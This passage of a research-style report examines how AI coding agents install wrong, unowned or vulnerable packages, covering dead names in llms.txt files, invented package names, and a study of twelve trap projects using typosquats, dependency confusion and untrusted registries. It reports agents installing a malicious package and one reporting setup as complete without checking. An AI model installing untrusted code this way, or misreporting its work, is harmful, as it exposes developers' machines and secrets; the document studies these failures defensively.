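| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
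| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, known-vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a safe version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus new vulnerabilities | –98 | +1,316 |

Nobody is known to have planted these version numbers, unlike the ones in the setup files that Bagmar and Saraf used to test agents. Developers usually reserve a new major version for changes that may break existing programs, so a vulnerable version that can be fixed only by a major upgrade is often far out of date. Such versions made up nearly three times as large a share of the agents' vulnerable choices. That would fit versions learned from old training data, but the study did not trace where any number came from.

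The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Singla and colleagues warn that they don't know whether agents and people were doing the same kinds of task, and their counts suggest the tasks differed. People made almost ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two. Some of the human pull requests were presumably large maintenance updates, which would fix many flaws at once. The gap between –98 and +1,316 may therefore reflect who gets the maintenance work more than who judges versions better. The same problem affects the gap between 2.46% and 1.64%, but less.

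### Unowned names in official files

A vulnerable version still belongs to the package's developers, but some installation instructions name packages or domains that nobody owns. In August 2026, a group of researchers including Alon Hertz reported finding such instructions in llms.txt files, which are guides to websites for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes the format, which Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed in September 2024. A file has a title, a short summary and lists of links with notes, so that a model doesn't have to work through the site's ordinary pages. Some sites add a longer version called llms-full.txt. Software companies often include installation steps in these files.

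Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that the researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files of the two kinds. Of these, 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

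Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, which identifies the group as Pandex, gives somewhat different numbers, 8,565 files and 237 dead references. The number of dead references may be compatible with Schneier's figure, since one file can contain several references, but either this file count or Schneier's is probably a mistake.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists ordinary causes for the bad references: human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes, and documentation that an AI had made up. The packages spanned six registries, and the domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses at hosting services.

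To find out whether anybody followed these instructions, the researchers registered a handful of the names and published a harmless package under each that contacted their server when it ran. A Fortune 500 company's machine responded within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. 三村 (2026), in a Japanese summary titled *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, reports that the first response came in four minutes and that a second Fortune 500 company responded within the hour. The researchers took no data and have not named the companies.

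In one case, a stranger had already registered the package name. Documentation for agents from Clerk, a company that provides login systems, gave a command by its short name. The npm tool that runs such commands looks for the program on the user's machine and, if it isn't there, downloads whatever package has that name from the registry. The stranger's package sent information about the machine to an outside server during installation. Clerk has since changed its documentation to name the official package, according to 三村.

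Hertz distinguishes this from prompt injection because a real company can write a harmless instruction with no attacker involved, and the danger comes later, when someone else claims the name. It also differs from the planted guides in Shmueli's audit, which were false from the start. Here the text can be on the right company's own site and unaltered since publication. The ownership of something it mentions has changed, and nobody can detect that by inspecting the page alone.

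The agents probably used the installation line as they would one in a README, and a person who copied it from the vendor's site would have made the same mistake. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "An agent doesn't distinguish between a page and a command." That claim is too broad, since Claude Code followed none of the blunt orders in Qu and colleagues' tests.

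### What the responses can and cannot show

Every running program has a parent, the program that started it, which has its own parent. When an agent installs a package, this chain typically leads from the package manager to a command shell and then to the agent's harness. The researchers' test packages recorded the chain. Schneier reports that the records showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent had installed test packages.

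This is much better evidence than a co-author line on a code change, like the one in the PromptMink case, because it ties an agent to the installation itself. But the chain records only programs, so it can't show which page the agent had read, whether the user had asked for the package by name, whether someone clicked to approve the command, or whether the machine held anything valuable. Companies also install new packages automatically on isolated machines to inspect them, so a response within minutes doesn't necessarily come from a developer at work.

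In laboratory tests, the researchers gave agents tasks that mentioned only a vendor's name, using five model set-ups and two command-line harnesses. 三村 writes that in some runs the agents found the vendor's documentation by themselves and installed the unregistered package. So a vague request can lead an agent to install a package whose name nobody owns, even if no person points it to the documentation.

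These results don't give a success rate, which would be the number of installations by agents divided by the number of times an agent read one of the files and had a reason to install the package. The test packages recorded only installations, so the researchers couldn't distinguish agents that read a file and decided against the package from agents that never opened the file. A few dozen responses could mean that nearly every agent complied or that one in a thousand did. They do show that current products install these packages inside large companies, without any persuasive text from an attacker.

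### How common the files are

Estimates of how many websites have an llms.txt file vary widely. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web, requested the file from a large random sample of reachable sites and received a text file from 11.72% of them. It also cites three other estimates: under 0.005% of all websites from Sistrix, about 2% from the Web Almanac for 2025, and 28% of 137,210 domains from Ahrefs. These estimates cover different populations, so they conflict less than they seem to.

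Most of the files are irrelevant to coding agents. A restaurant's llms.txt, for example, has no installation command that could go wrong. Common Crawl's fuller report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, attributes 41% of the 584,107 files in its collection to Wix, a website builder, and another 22% to search-ranking plugins. Software documentation platforms produced only 0.47%, although some software companies' files must be among the third with no identified origin. The 1.5% from Hertz and colleagues' sample of large companies should not be applied to the whole collection, and Common Crawl did not check whether package names had owners.

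Its search for prompt injection placed ten files in the most severe category, and after reading all ten, the analysts judged four to be genuine. Each of the four was deliberate and seemed to come from a technically minded person making a point or a joke. In contrast, another file the analysts found had become inaccurate without any intent to mislead. It listed Common Crawl's own crawler as blocked, but the file that controls crawlers on that site let it in.

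Readership may be low too. Ahrefs found that nobody had requested 97% of the files it studied, so the danger from the average file is small. But webhosting.today's *The File Nobody Watches* (2026) argues that an attack needs only one agent, acting for one customer, to trust the file once. It adds that people don't browse these files and monitoring tools don't check them. Low readership therefore limits how many agents encounter a bad reference, but also lets the reference stay there for longer.

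### Names that models invent

A wrong package name can also come from the model itself, since language models sometimes make up plausible names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a model to suggest it again, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Checking the vendor's documentation will usually expose an invented name, but if the documentation itself contains the unowned name, checking it makes the agent more confident in the mistake.

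In the standard measurement, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package names that commercial models generated did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries.

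| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini does best in the last column partly because it refused or failed to provide code for 31.5% of the questions. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer an outlier, but the best result is almost identical to 2024's best of 3.59%. Developers have released stronger models since April.

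All five models invented the same 104 names, so someone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov suggests that models invent names partly because they learned from tutorials and documentation that call a package by an informal name or by the name used inside a program, which can differ from its registry name.

An invented name does harm only if someone has registered it. Of 2,282 names the models invented, people registered 25, or 1.1%, within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. If names the models invent often and names they invent rarely are equally likely to be registered, about one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered name, and an unknown fraction of those would be dangerous. Older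 registrations add to the risk, because the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov's list of 104 package names shared by all five models was public by mistake for six months. People registered only one of them, about the same share as among unpublished names, which is some evidence that attackers weren't using the list. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, since it could reliably have detected only a rise in the share registered to about 10%.

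The experiment did not cover agents that look things up. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, so a smaller share of invented names probably ends up in the finished project. Once somebody registers the name, the agent no longer gets that error, which was its best clue that the name was invented.

### Whether fresh documentation is the cure

Letting agents read current documentation is a good remedy for outdated information about interfaces, because a model's training data can't include functions that developers introduced after training ended. The llms.txt hub's *sf llms context* lists a file made for this purpose, which pairs outdated code that AI tools tend to write for Salesforce, a business software platform, with the current version. Mistakes in such documentation are also fairly likely to be noticed, because a call to a nonexistent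 function fails as soon as the agent runs it.

But a page fetched today may not have been updated recently. The files in Hertz and colleagues' study were meant to give agents current information, yet they contained the unowned names. Fetching also gives attackers more options. They can attack an agent that relies on memory only by registering a name that the model already tends to produce. If the agent reads documentation, they can also plant an entry in a shared collection or claim a name that an honest vendor has left unregistered, with immediate effect.

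Whether consulting a page is worth the risk therefore depends on what the agent takes from it. Reading current documentation to learn how to call a library already in the project corrects a frequent error at modest risk. Taking a new package name or download address from the same page is riskier, because a wrong one can lead the agent to run a stranger's code before any test could catch the mistake. The agent can't establish who owns the name now from either its memory or current documentation.

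Shipping interface documentation inside the package gives agents a current copy without another web lookup. Burns (2026), in *How We Got LLMs to Recommend Our Open Source Library*, recommends this along with short indexes and pages in a format that agents can read efficiently, though the evidence that bundling helps is still provisional. Bundled documentation arrives with the release it describes, so the two are much less likely to be mismatched. However, it arrives too late to help an agent choose a package, and if the package is malicious, the same person wrote the documentation.

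## Setup documents that lead agents to install the wrong package

Developers often ask a coding agent to set up a project they have just copied from GitHub. The agent reads the README, then looks for a dependency file, which lists the packages the project needs and sometimes specifies their exact versions. It then runs a command to install those packages and their dependencies. Finally, it starts the program to see if it works, but any hostile code in the packages may already have run during installation.

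Bagmar and Saraf point out that nobody in this process compares what arrives with what the developer wanted. The package manager can confirm that it reached the server named in the command, but not whether that server was the right one. Bagmar and Saraf list three properties that every installed package should have. Its name should be the one the developer intended, rather than a misspelling or plausible variant, it should come from a trusted source, and its version should have no known, unpatched vulnerability.

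A package can have the right name but come from the wrong source. In December 2022, PyTorch reported that someone had put a package on a public registry under the same name as one of PyTorch's internal dependencies. People who ran the standard installation command got the stranger's package, which stole login keys.

An attacker can break any of the three properties by editing documentation alone, in a new project, a copy of an existing one, or a proposed change to someone else's README. An honest company can also do it by accident, as with the unregistered names in llms.txt files. Attackers have already tried to make agents install malicious packages. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a file, found in a Downloads folder, that instructed Codex to install one. That file is closer to prompt injection than to poisoned documentation, because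 it gives the agent orders.

### Twelve faulty projects

Bagmar and Saraf built twelve small Python projects, each with working code and a trap, usually in the setup files. In June 2026 they tested nine pairs of harness and model on these projects. Claude Code ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran the same versions of Opus and Sonnet. Codex ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. Cursor used its automatic setting, which picks a model for each request.

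The same request in every run asked the agent to read the project files, install all the dependencies, and check that the main module loads, without mentioning security. Each pair attempted most projects ten times. For four of the wrong-name projects and the one with vulnerable versions, each pair made three runs with each of ten different packages. Counting both variants of one project, each pair completed 230 runs, for a total of 2,070 across all pairs.

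A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided the problem or pointed it out before installing. Runs were scored by fixed rules, based mainly on the packages on the machine at the end and their versions and sources. A language model helped label unclear runs, but its label could not override that record. Most of the misspelled names did not exist in the registry, so for those names the rules were applied to the agent's commands, and any attempt to install one counted as a failure.

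The agents also set up a few harmless projects as a control. They installed the right packages every time and raised no false alarms.

The table adds up the results of all nine pairs.

| Property at risk | Trap | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Intended name | Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 |
| | Misspelling in the dependency file | 270 of 270 |
| | Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 |
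| | Mostly missing or misplaced hyphens and dots | 217 of 270 |
| | README and dependency file disagree | 90 of 90 |
| | 377 misspellings in one dependency file | 44 of 90 |
| | Error message recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |
| Trusted source | Second registry also offers a fake "newer" version of a common tool | 55 of 90 |
| | Unknown registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| | Unknown registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
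| | Second registry named only inside the dependency file | 25 of 90 |
| | Build file changes the package manager's settings | 30 of 90 |
| Safe version | Dependency file fixes a vulnerable version | 0 of 270 |

These totals combine pairs with very different results. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code missed only vulnerable versions and caught the trap in all 200 of its other runs. Cursor caught the trap in only 2 of its 50 runs with an untrusted source.

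### Wrong names

Agents hardly ever fell for an obvious misspelling, and they never fell for one in the dependency file. Bagmar and Saraf say this is because installing from such a file forces the agent to read the name. That explanation fits a short file better than a long one, because the nine pairs caught the file with 377 misspellings in fewer than half their runs.

Names that differ from the real one by a hyphen or a dot were harder to catch. Cursor tried to install the wrong name in 28 of 30 runs. In Claude Code, Opus never did, but Haiku, the cheapest of the three models, caught the wrong name in 23 of 30 runs, more than Sonnet's 19. Each of the ten names got past at least one pairing of tool and model, so the result isn't due to a few unusually deceptive names.

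Misspelled package names have long fooled people. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models resist them because security advisories in their training data often discuss such names. Warnings about registry addresses are far rarer in that data. The study did not test this hypothesis.

### Untrusted sources

A second registry is often legitimate. Companies keep private packages on their own servers, and PyTorch hosts some versions of its software at a separate address. Bagmar and Saraf found that address in more than 10,000 dependency files on GitHub. An agent that refused every additional registry would be useless in many workplaces. Most of the models apparently treated the added registry's address as ordinary configuration.

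In one project, a private package was available only from the second registry, so the agent had a good reason to use that registry. But it also offered a common testing tool with an implausibly high version number. Python's package manager looks in both registries and takes the higher version, so installing the private package could also replace the well-known tool with a stranger's copy. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

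All five pairs that used Claude Code or Copilot avoided this trap in every run, while the Codex and Cursor pairs avoided it in a combined 5 of 40 runs. Some of the good results may have been luck. Splitting the installation into separate commands can keep the tool from coming from the wrong registry, but the models that did this were preventing version conflicts and had not detected anything suspicious.

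With the unknown registry on the same machine, Opus deliberately checked the package in the runs where it refused. It downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code, which searched the machine's settings for secrets. In one failed run, Sonnet never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete. The code was openly malicious, and a subtler fault would probably have been harder to spot this way.

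Agents don't always read code before running it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes tests in which an agent using Opus read a README carefully, over several screens, then ran the project's setup script without opening it. Neither of the two models tested opened the script in any run.

An agent can also read the right file and still miss the attack. In the project whose build file changed the package manager's settings, Haiku often quoted the altered settings but took them for the company's internal infrastructure. Opus followed the chain from the build file to the settings to the fake version, unpacked the package and refused.

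The researchers repeated some of the tests on npm and on Cargo, Rust's package manager, with Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed from the untrusted registry without comment in both. Opus refused once, when the npm registry was at a public address, and otherwise installed first and warned afterwards. All three models caught the misspelled Cargo package, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected it only because the name did not exist and the build failed, a clue they would not have had if the name had been registered.

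### Changing only the harness

Opus caught the registry on the same machine in all ten of its Claude Code runs. To test whether the model alone explained this result, Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model 30 times in Copilot CLI on an identical copy of the project. It caught the problem in nine of those runs. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 9,000 such comparisons.

Claude Code was not the safer harness in general, as the other comparisons show.

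| Model | Trap | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Registry at a public address | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Changed package manager settings | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hyphens, dots and misspellings with an excuse | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code normally asking for approval before it runs a command, which they argue gives the model a moment to act on its doubts. They attribute the second result to security guidance in Copilot's standing instructions, which seems to apply to unfamiliar public addresses but not to local ones. When the package names were wrong, Claude Code tended to run the README's installation line as written, while Copilot tended to rewrite the dependency file first.

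These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because changing the harness changes the instructions, the tools and the approval step together. There is also some evidence that the pause for approval isn't the explanation. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) compared two simple harnesses that differed only in whether the agent had to request approval for each command. The agents looked at a project's security records before installing in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. The pause alone did not make these agents careful, although a script granted every request and the checks were too rare for the study to detect a modest benefit.

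The harness may matter more for security than for ordinary programming. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran the same 80 coding tasks in two harnesses each for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no clear average advantage for either harness. The comparison with Bagmar and Saraf's results is loose, because only one of Arjmandi's harnesses was closely related to any they used for the same model. Still, it suggests that a team can't judge a harness's security by how many tasks it completes.

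A statement like "Sonnet catches untrusted registries" can be true in one harness and false in another. Anyone who tests a model for this kind of mistake has to test it in the harness their developers use, and probably again after each update.

### Why a late warning counts as a failure

Every agent installed all ten vulnerable versions in the study. Each version belonged to a widely used package and had a published flaw, and the researchers confirmed that all ten installed and loaded properly on three recent versions of Python.

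The agents were partly following instructions. The developer had asked for the project's dependencies, the project had fixed those versions, and an agent that silently upgraded them might have broken something. But a warning before installation would have counted as catching the problem, and no agent gave one.

Opus warned about the flaws after installing, in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. The other seven pairs of model and tool never mentioned them. Bagmar and Saraf score a late warning as a failure because a hostile package may already have copied the developer's passwords by then, and removing the package doesn't undo that.

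This reasoning is strongest for wrong names and untrusted sources. A vulnerable version of a legitimate package does no harm until the program uses the vulnerable code and someone exploits it, so a developer who reads the warning can still upgrade before release. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge this difference and report late warnings separately from cases with no warning. For versions, Opus's 28 warnings could reasonably count as a partial success.

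Agents tried to install a wrong name in 91 runs across the four single-name projects and flagged the mistake afterwards in 68 of them. These late warnings may make the agents look better than they were. Since the names weren't registered, the command would normally have failed, and a failed installation is a strong hint that the name is wrong. An attacker who had registered the name would have removed that hint.

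In a separate experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of PyPI, npm and Cargo. The Python and Cargo tools print no security warnings, and neither model gave any for those installs. npm automatically reports known flaws after installation. Opus passed this report on in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one.

It is odd that Opus gave no warnings about the Python packages, since it gave 28 in the main test. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to the task's framing, which did differ in that the request itself named the vulnerable version. But the flaws in this experiment came from a 2026 set of advisories, while those in the main test dated from 2020 to 2024. Some of the newer flaws may not have been in Opus's training data, in which case different framing would not have led it to warn about them.

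### Knowledge the agents did not use

The models could describe the older vulnerabilities when asked directly. Bagmar and Saraf therefore tested how much of this knowledge the models would use when given a security instruction. The tests used the three Codex models, the registry hidden in a dependency file, and one vulnerable version. Each percentage is based on 15 runs.

| Added instruction | Hidden registry caught | Vulnerable version caught |
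|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any source other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The starting point of 0% is probably too low. In the main experiment, the same three models caught the hidden registry in 9 of 30 runs without any security instruction. A rise from 30% to 93% would still be large. But the last instruction nearly tells the models what to look for, and Bagmar and Saraf don't report how often agents with these instructions would object to a company's legitimate private registry.

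None of the four conditions mentioned versions. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to check every version against known flaws before installing, its catches rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. That test used a different model and harness and covered one package, so nobody knows whether the Codex models would have improved as much. Together, the results suggest that an instruction mostly helps with the property it names. Putting "check your sources" in a standing prompt therefore probably won't make an agent check versions too.

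In a further test, Sonnet installed the package from the untrusted local registry in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a quick security review, Sonnet identified the problem every time. The package had already run by then, but the review is still useful for cleaning up, and it shows that Sonnet could recognise the danger.

Agents were much more suspicious of advice in an error message. One project's code contained an error message recommending an unrelated package, and all nine pairs declined to install it in every run. Some noted that neither the README nor the dependency file listed the package. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents suspend this scepticism when the advice comes from a project's own setup files.

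That conclusion is probably broadly right, but the comparison has other differences that could explain the result. The recommended package was also unnecessary, because the project already contained a module that did the job, and some agents gave that as their reason. In many Codex runs the message never appeared, since the program found the local module first. Agents also don't always resist. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which Claude Code ran the fix suggested by a setup error. An error that blocks the task gives an agent a stronger reason to comply than one that recommends a package it doesn't need.

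### A check before the command runs

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that reads each Python installation command in Claude Code before it runs. The program applies seven tests and blocks the command if any test fails.

| Property | What the program tests |
|---|---|
| Intended name | Whether the name is nearly identical to a popular one, whether it exists on PyPI, and whether its first release is under 30 days old |
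| Trusted source | Whether the command, the dependency file or the package manager's settings point to an unapproved registry |
| Safe version | Whether a public vulnerability database lists a flaw that a later version fixes |

The program caught ten of the eleven kinds of trap it was tested on, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. The test did not include the file with 377 misspellings. The program missed the package recommended by the error message, because that package exists on PyPI and the program can't trace where the agent got the idea to install it. The agents had caught that one themselves.

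The result of ten out of eleven is weak evidence about new attacks, because the researchers designed the program around these same projects and didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. The program also recognises only certain installation commands, and some tools install packages from a project's configuration without naming any. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) report in *YUL* that agents often type a version straight into a file. Automated build files on GitHub, for instance, can use outside software without any installation command to inspect.

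The name and source tests falsely flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, or 0.5%. All five had names one character away from another real package. This low rate excludes the age test, which every legitimate package would fail for its first month, and very popular packages are the least likely to be new.

The version test could interrupt people often. Bagmar and Saraf's searches of GitHub found roughly 155,000 Python projects that pinned a recent vulnerable version of one of only 20 packages. The warnings would identify real flaws, but a developer who wants to look at an old project for five minutes may not care, and people tend to switch off checks that keep stopping them.

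The agent also has to believe the program. When Sharma and colleagues had a similar program send corrections to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model flagged possible prompt injection in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub's build files. The harness had delivered the correction as an ordinary tool error that didn't identify its author. Opus 5.5 didn't object in Claude Code, where the standing prompt tells the model to treat these messages as coming from the user. Distrust of error messages protected agents in the earlier test, but it can evidently also make them doubt a genuine warning.

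### Newer models

Companies have replaced most of the models in this study since June 2026. Two later studies include newer models, but neither uses the same twelve projects.

To study which package versions agents choose themselves, Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any package, and ran each three times. In runs where the agent added the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

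Most of Opus's outdated versions were in GitHub's build files, where agents had no command to fetch the latest version and wrote one from memory. All 30 runs there used an outdated version, compared with 12 of 116 across the other five package systems. None did in Python or npm, where agents mostly used commands that look up the current version. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and agents sometimes chose an older one on purpose because the project needed it. The study also doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would question a vulnerable version found in someone else's dependency file.

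Shan's experiment bears more directly on the question of trusted sources. Shan took six research software projects and added records that a careful installer could inspect, such as a digital signature from the maintainers or a signed statement of how they built the release. In some copies, the wrong person had signed. The agents then had to install the software from the copy they were given.

In 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened such a record before deciding whether to install. All nine were among Claude Sonnet 5's 360 trials, a rate of 2.5%. The overall figure is a little unfair to current models, since 1,200 of the trials used Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model that typically finished in about two steps. But in a smaller supplement with stronger models, Kimi K2.6 opened a record in 1 of 72 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in none of 72 and Claude Fable 5 in none of 50. About half of these trials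 were controls with nothing added to find. No model in any trial ran a command to verify a signature.

Opening a signature file without verifying the signature doesn't show that a package is authentic, so a forged signature would have worked as well as a real one. The setting may have discouraged checking, though. The user had supplied the software, so the agent had little reason to doubt its origin, and the machines had no internet connection. The trials also contained no malicious packages, so they don't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse an untrusted registry as Opus 4.8 did. But they suggest that newer models are unlikely to routinely check a package's origin.

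### Whether a person would have noticed

Bagmar and Saraf did not test human developers on the twelve projects. They argue that a person at least sees the command before pressing Enter and might notice a strange address. That is reasonable, but how often people notice is unknown. They cite earlier research in which developers judged packages by reputation rather than by reading the code, which suggests that many developers would have installed the vulnerable versions too.

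The closest evidence on whether people would notice a wrong package name comes from *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen people from a European university each reviewed three READMEs, all with planted text that would have leaked private data. Nobody identified the planted text as suspicious. However, the researchers had asked for comments on clarity rather than security, the participants weren't installing anything, and the planted text consisted of orders to an agent rather than wrong package names.

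Singla and colleagues' comparison of real code changes can't settle this either, because the agents and the people may have had different tasks. A proper test would give developers the same twelve projects and the same request, and record what they installed. Without that test, the twelve-project study supports the claim that agents install bad packages from setup files, but not that they do so more often than developers.

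## How an agent should judge a technical source

A coding agent usually needs to decide whether to act on one claim, such as that a project needs a certain package or that a function takes a certain argument, rather than whether the whole source is trustworthy. The same page can be right about the package and wrong about the argument. Bagmar and Saraf found that models often have relevant security knowledge that they don't use during setup, so it helps to tell the agent explicitly what to check.

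An agent should decide how much to trust a technical claim by considering who published it, whether it applies to the installed version, how old it is, whether other sources independently agree, what the publisher stands to gain, and whether the agent can test it. Any of these can mislead, and an attacker can fake most of them.

### Signs of reliability and how they fail

An agent should judge a publisher mainly by what it controls. The people who run a vendor's domain or a project's repository usually know how the software works, because they decide how it works. A page hosted elsewhere lacks that authority, even if it is labeled the official guide. Names, logos and account histories are easy to fake, as the fraudulent Solana interface showed. A publisher can also lose control of a page without any visible change to it, for example when a domain registration lapses.

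Official status identifies who published the advice, but the advice may still be outdated or unsafe. For example, the llms.txt files that pointed to unowned packages were on the companies' own sites. Official documentation still deserves more trust on average than a forum answer, as Acar and colleagues' study of human programmers suggests.

Correct advice about one version can be wrong about another, and ordinary search is bad at telling versions apart. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about a parameter in version 2.0. The top results were pages on versions 2.1 to 2.5, because the version number had too little effect on the embedding. Restricting the search by version improved ordinary retrieval by 21 to 47 points. An agent can usually find the installed version in the project itself. But the version label on a web page is only the author's claim, and a match with the installed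 version doesn't make the advice safe if that version has a known flaw.

A recent date doesn't guarantee that everything in a source is current. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three outdated lines in the files that tell agents how to work on a project. Each line was correct until the code changed, and each remained through later edits to its file, 13 of them in one case. An agent that relied on the date of the file's last edit would have taken all three lines for current.

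Knowing whether the code has changed since someone last revised the passage about it is more useful than knowing the passage's date. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that checks for this and warns the agent at the start of a session. In the same project, outdated specifications had misled agents at least twice, and the resulting code looked fine until testing. Publishers can also easily put a false date on a page. A package's newness is itself a reason for caution, because attackers often register new names.

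Agreement between sources adds evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. Ten tutorials may all be based on one forum answer, or one person may have published all ten. Identical code and shared mistakes are good clues to a common origin, but their absence proves little now that a language model can rewrite the same claim ten times without repeating a sentence.

A publisher's interest matters more for some claims than for others. A vendor is a poor judge of whether its library is better than a competitor's, but it has good reason to describe the library's functions accurately, because customers complain when the examples fail. Some publishers disclose their interest, as Shmueli did in the Context Hub audit, but a dishonest one can hide it by posing as a satisfied user.

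Finally, a claim is safer to act on if the agent can test it, provided the test covers the right thing, which for the download function is the path check. Sometimes the test doesn't run. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, one of the outdated lines gave a command for running a project's tests, but the command named a folder that no longer existed. Agents often passed the command's output through a second program, which reported success when no tests had run. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated line, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair tested nothing. The agents usually recovered and fixed the bug, but none of them corrected the outdated line.

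Agents may also test less after reading documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 real coding sessions. Shortly after an agent consulted documentation, it was about a quarter as likely to run a test as at other times. This is partly because agents often read at the start of a task, when there is nothing to test, but the odds of testing were still 61% lower after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work. They saw no agent explicitly check its code against documentation. They could observe only documents inside the project, mostly instruction files and the agents' own notes, so the result may not hold for web pages.

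### Four pages, or one page four times

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much independence matters. Suppose an agent comes across an unfamiliar package, and packages like it have a 20% chance of being sound, meaning that they do what they promise and contain nothing harmful. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that each independent recommendation is three times likelier if the package is sound than if it isn't. Every such recommendation multiplies the odds by three, so after n of them

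odds = 0.25 × 3ⁿ and probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| What the agent finds | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the package is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 1 | 20% |
| One page | 3 | 43% |
| Four copies of one page | 3 | 43% |
| Two independent pages, each copied once | 9 | 69% |
| Four independent pages | 81 | 95% |
| Four pages that an attacker could place at will | 1 | 20% |

The 20% and the factor of three are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. The pages in the last row don't change the chance because they could exist whether or not the package is sound. If only attackers planted such pages, finding them would lower the chance below 20%.

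In practice an agent can't be sure which row applies, and even a small risk of planted pages makes unanimous praise much weaker evidence. Suppose an honest page recommends a sound package 60% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, which keeps the ratio at three. Four honest pages would all recommend a sound package 13% of the time and an unsound one 0.16% of the time. If one unsound package in twenty has a publisher who plants all four pages, the figure for unsound packages rises to about 5.2%. Unanimous praise then multiplies the odds that the package is sound by only 2.5 instead of 81, and the chance that it is sound drops from 95% to 39%. More pages of the same kind would not help, because the same publisher could plant those too.

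Philosophers have debated a similar problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a novice shouldn't simply count the experts on each side, because experts who rely on the same information can agree without adding evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often unwise but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument.

Copied technical advice gives some support to Coady's side. If developers tend to try out a recommendation before repeating it, each copy is slightly more likely when the package is sound. If each of the three copies is 1.2 times as likely in that case, the 43% in the table would become 56%. A copy made automatically by a content farm would still add no evidence.

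### When a check is worth its cost

How sure the agent needs to be depends on what could go wrong. A check is worthwhile when

chance of harm × cost of harm > cost of checking

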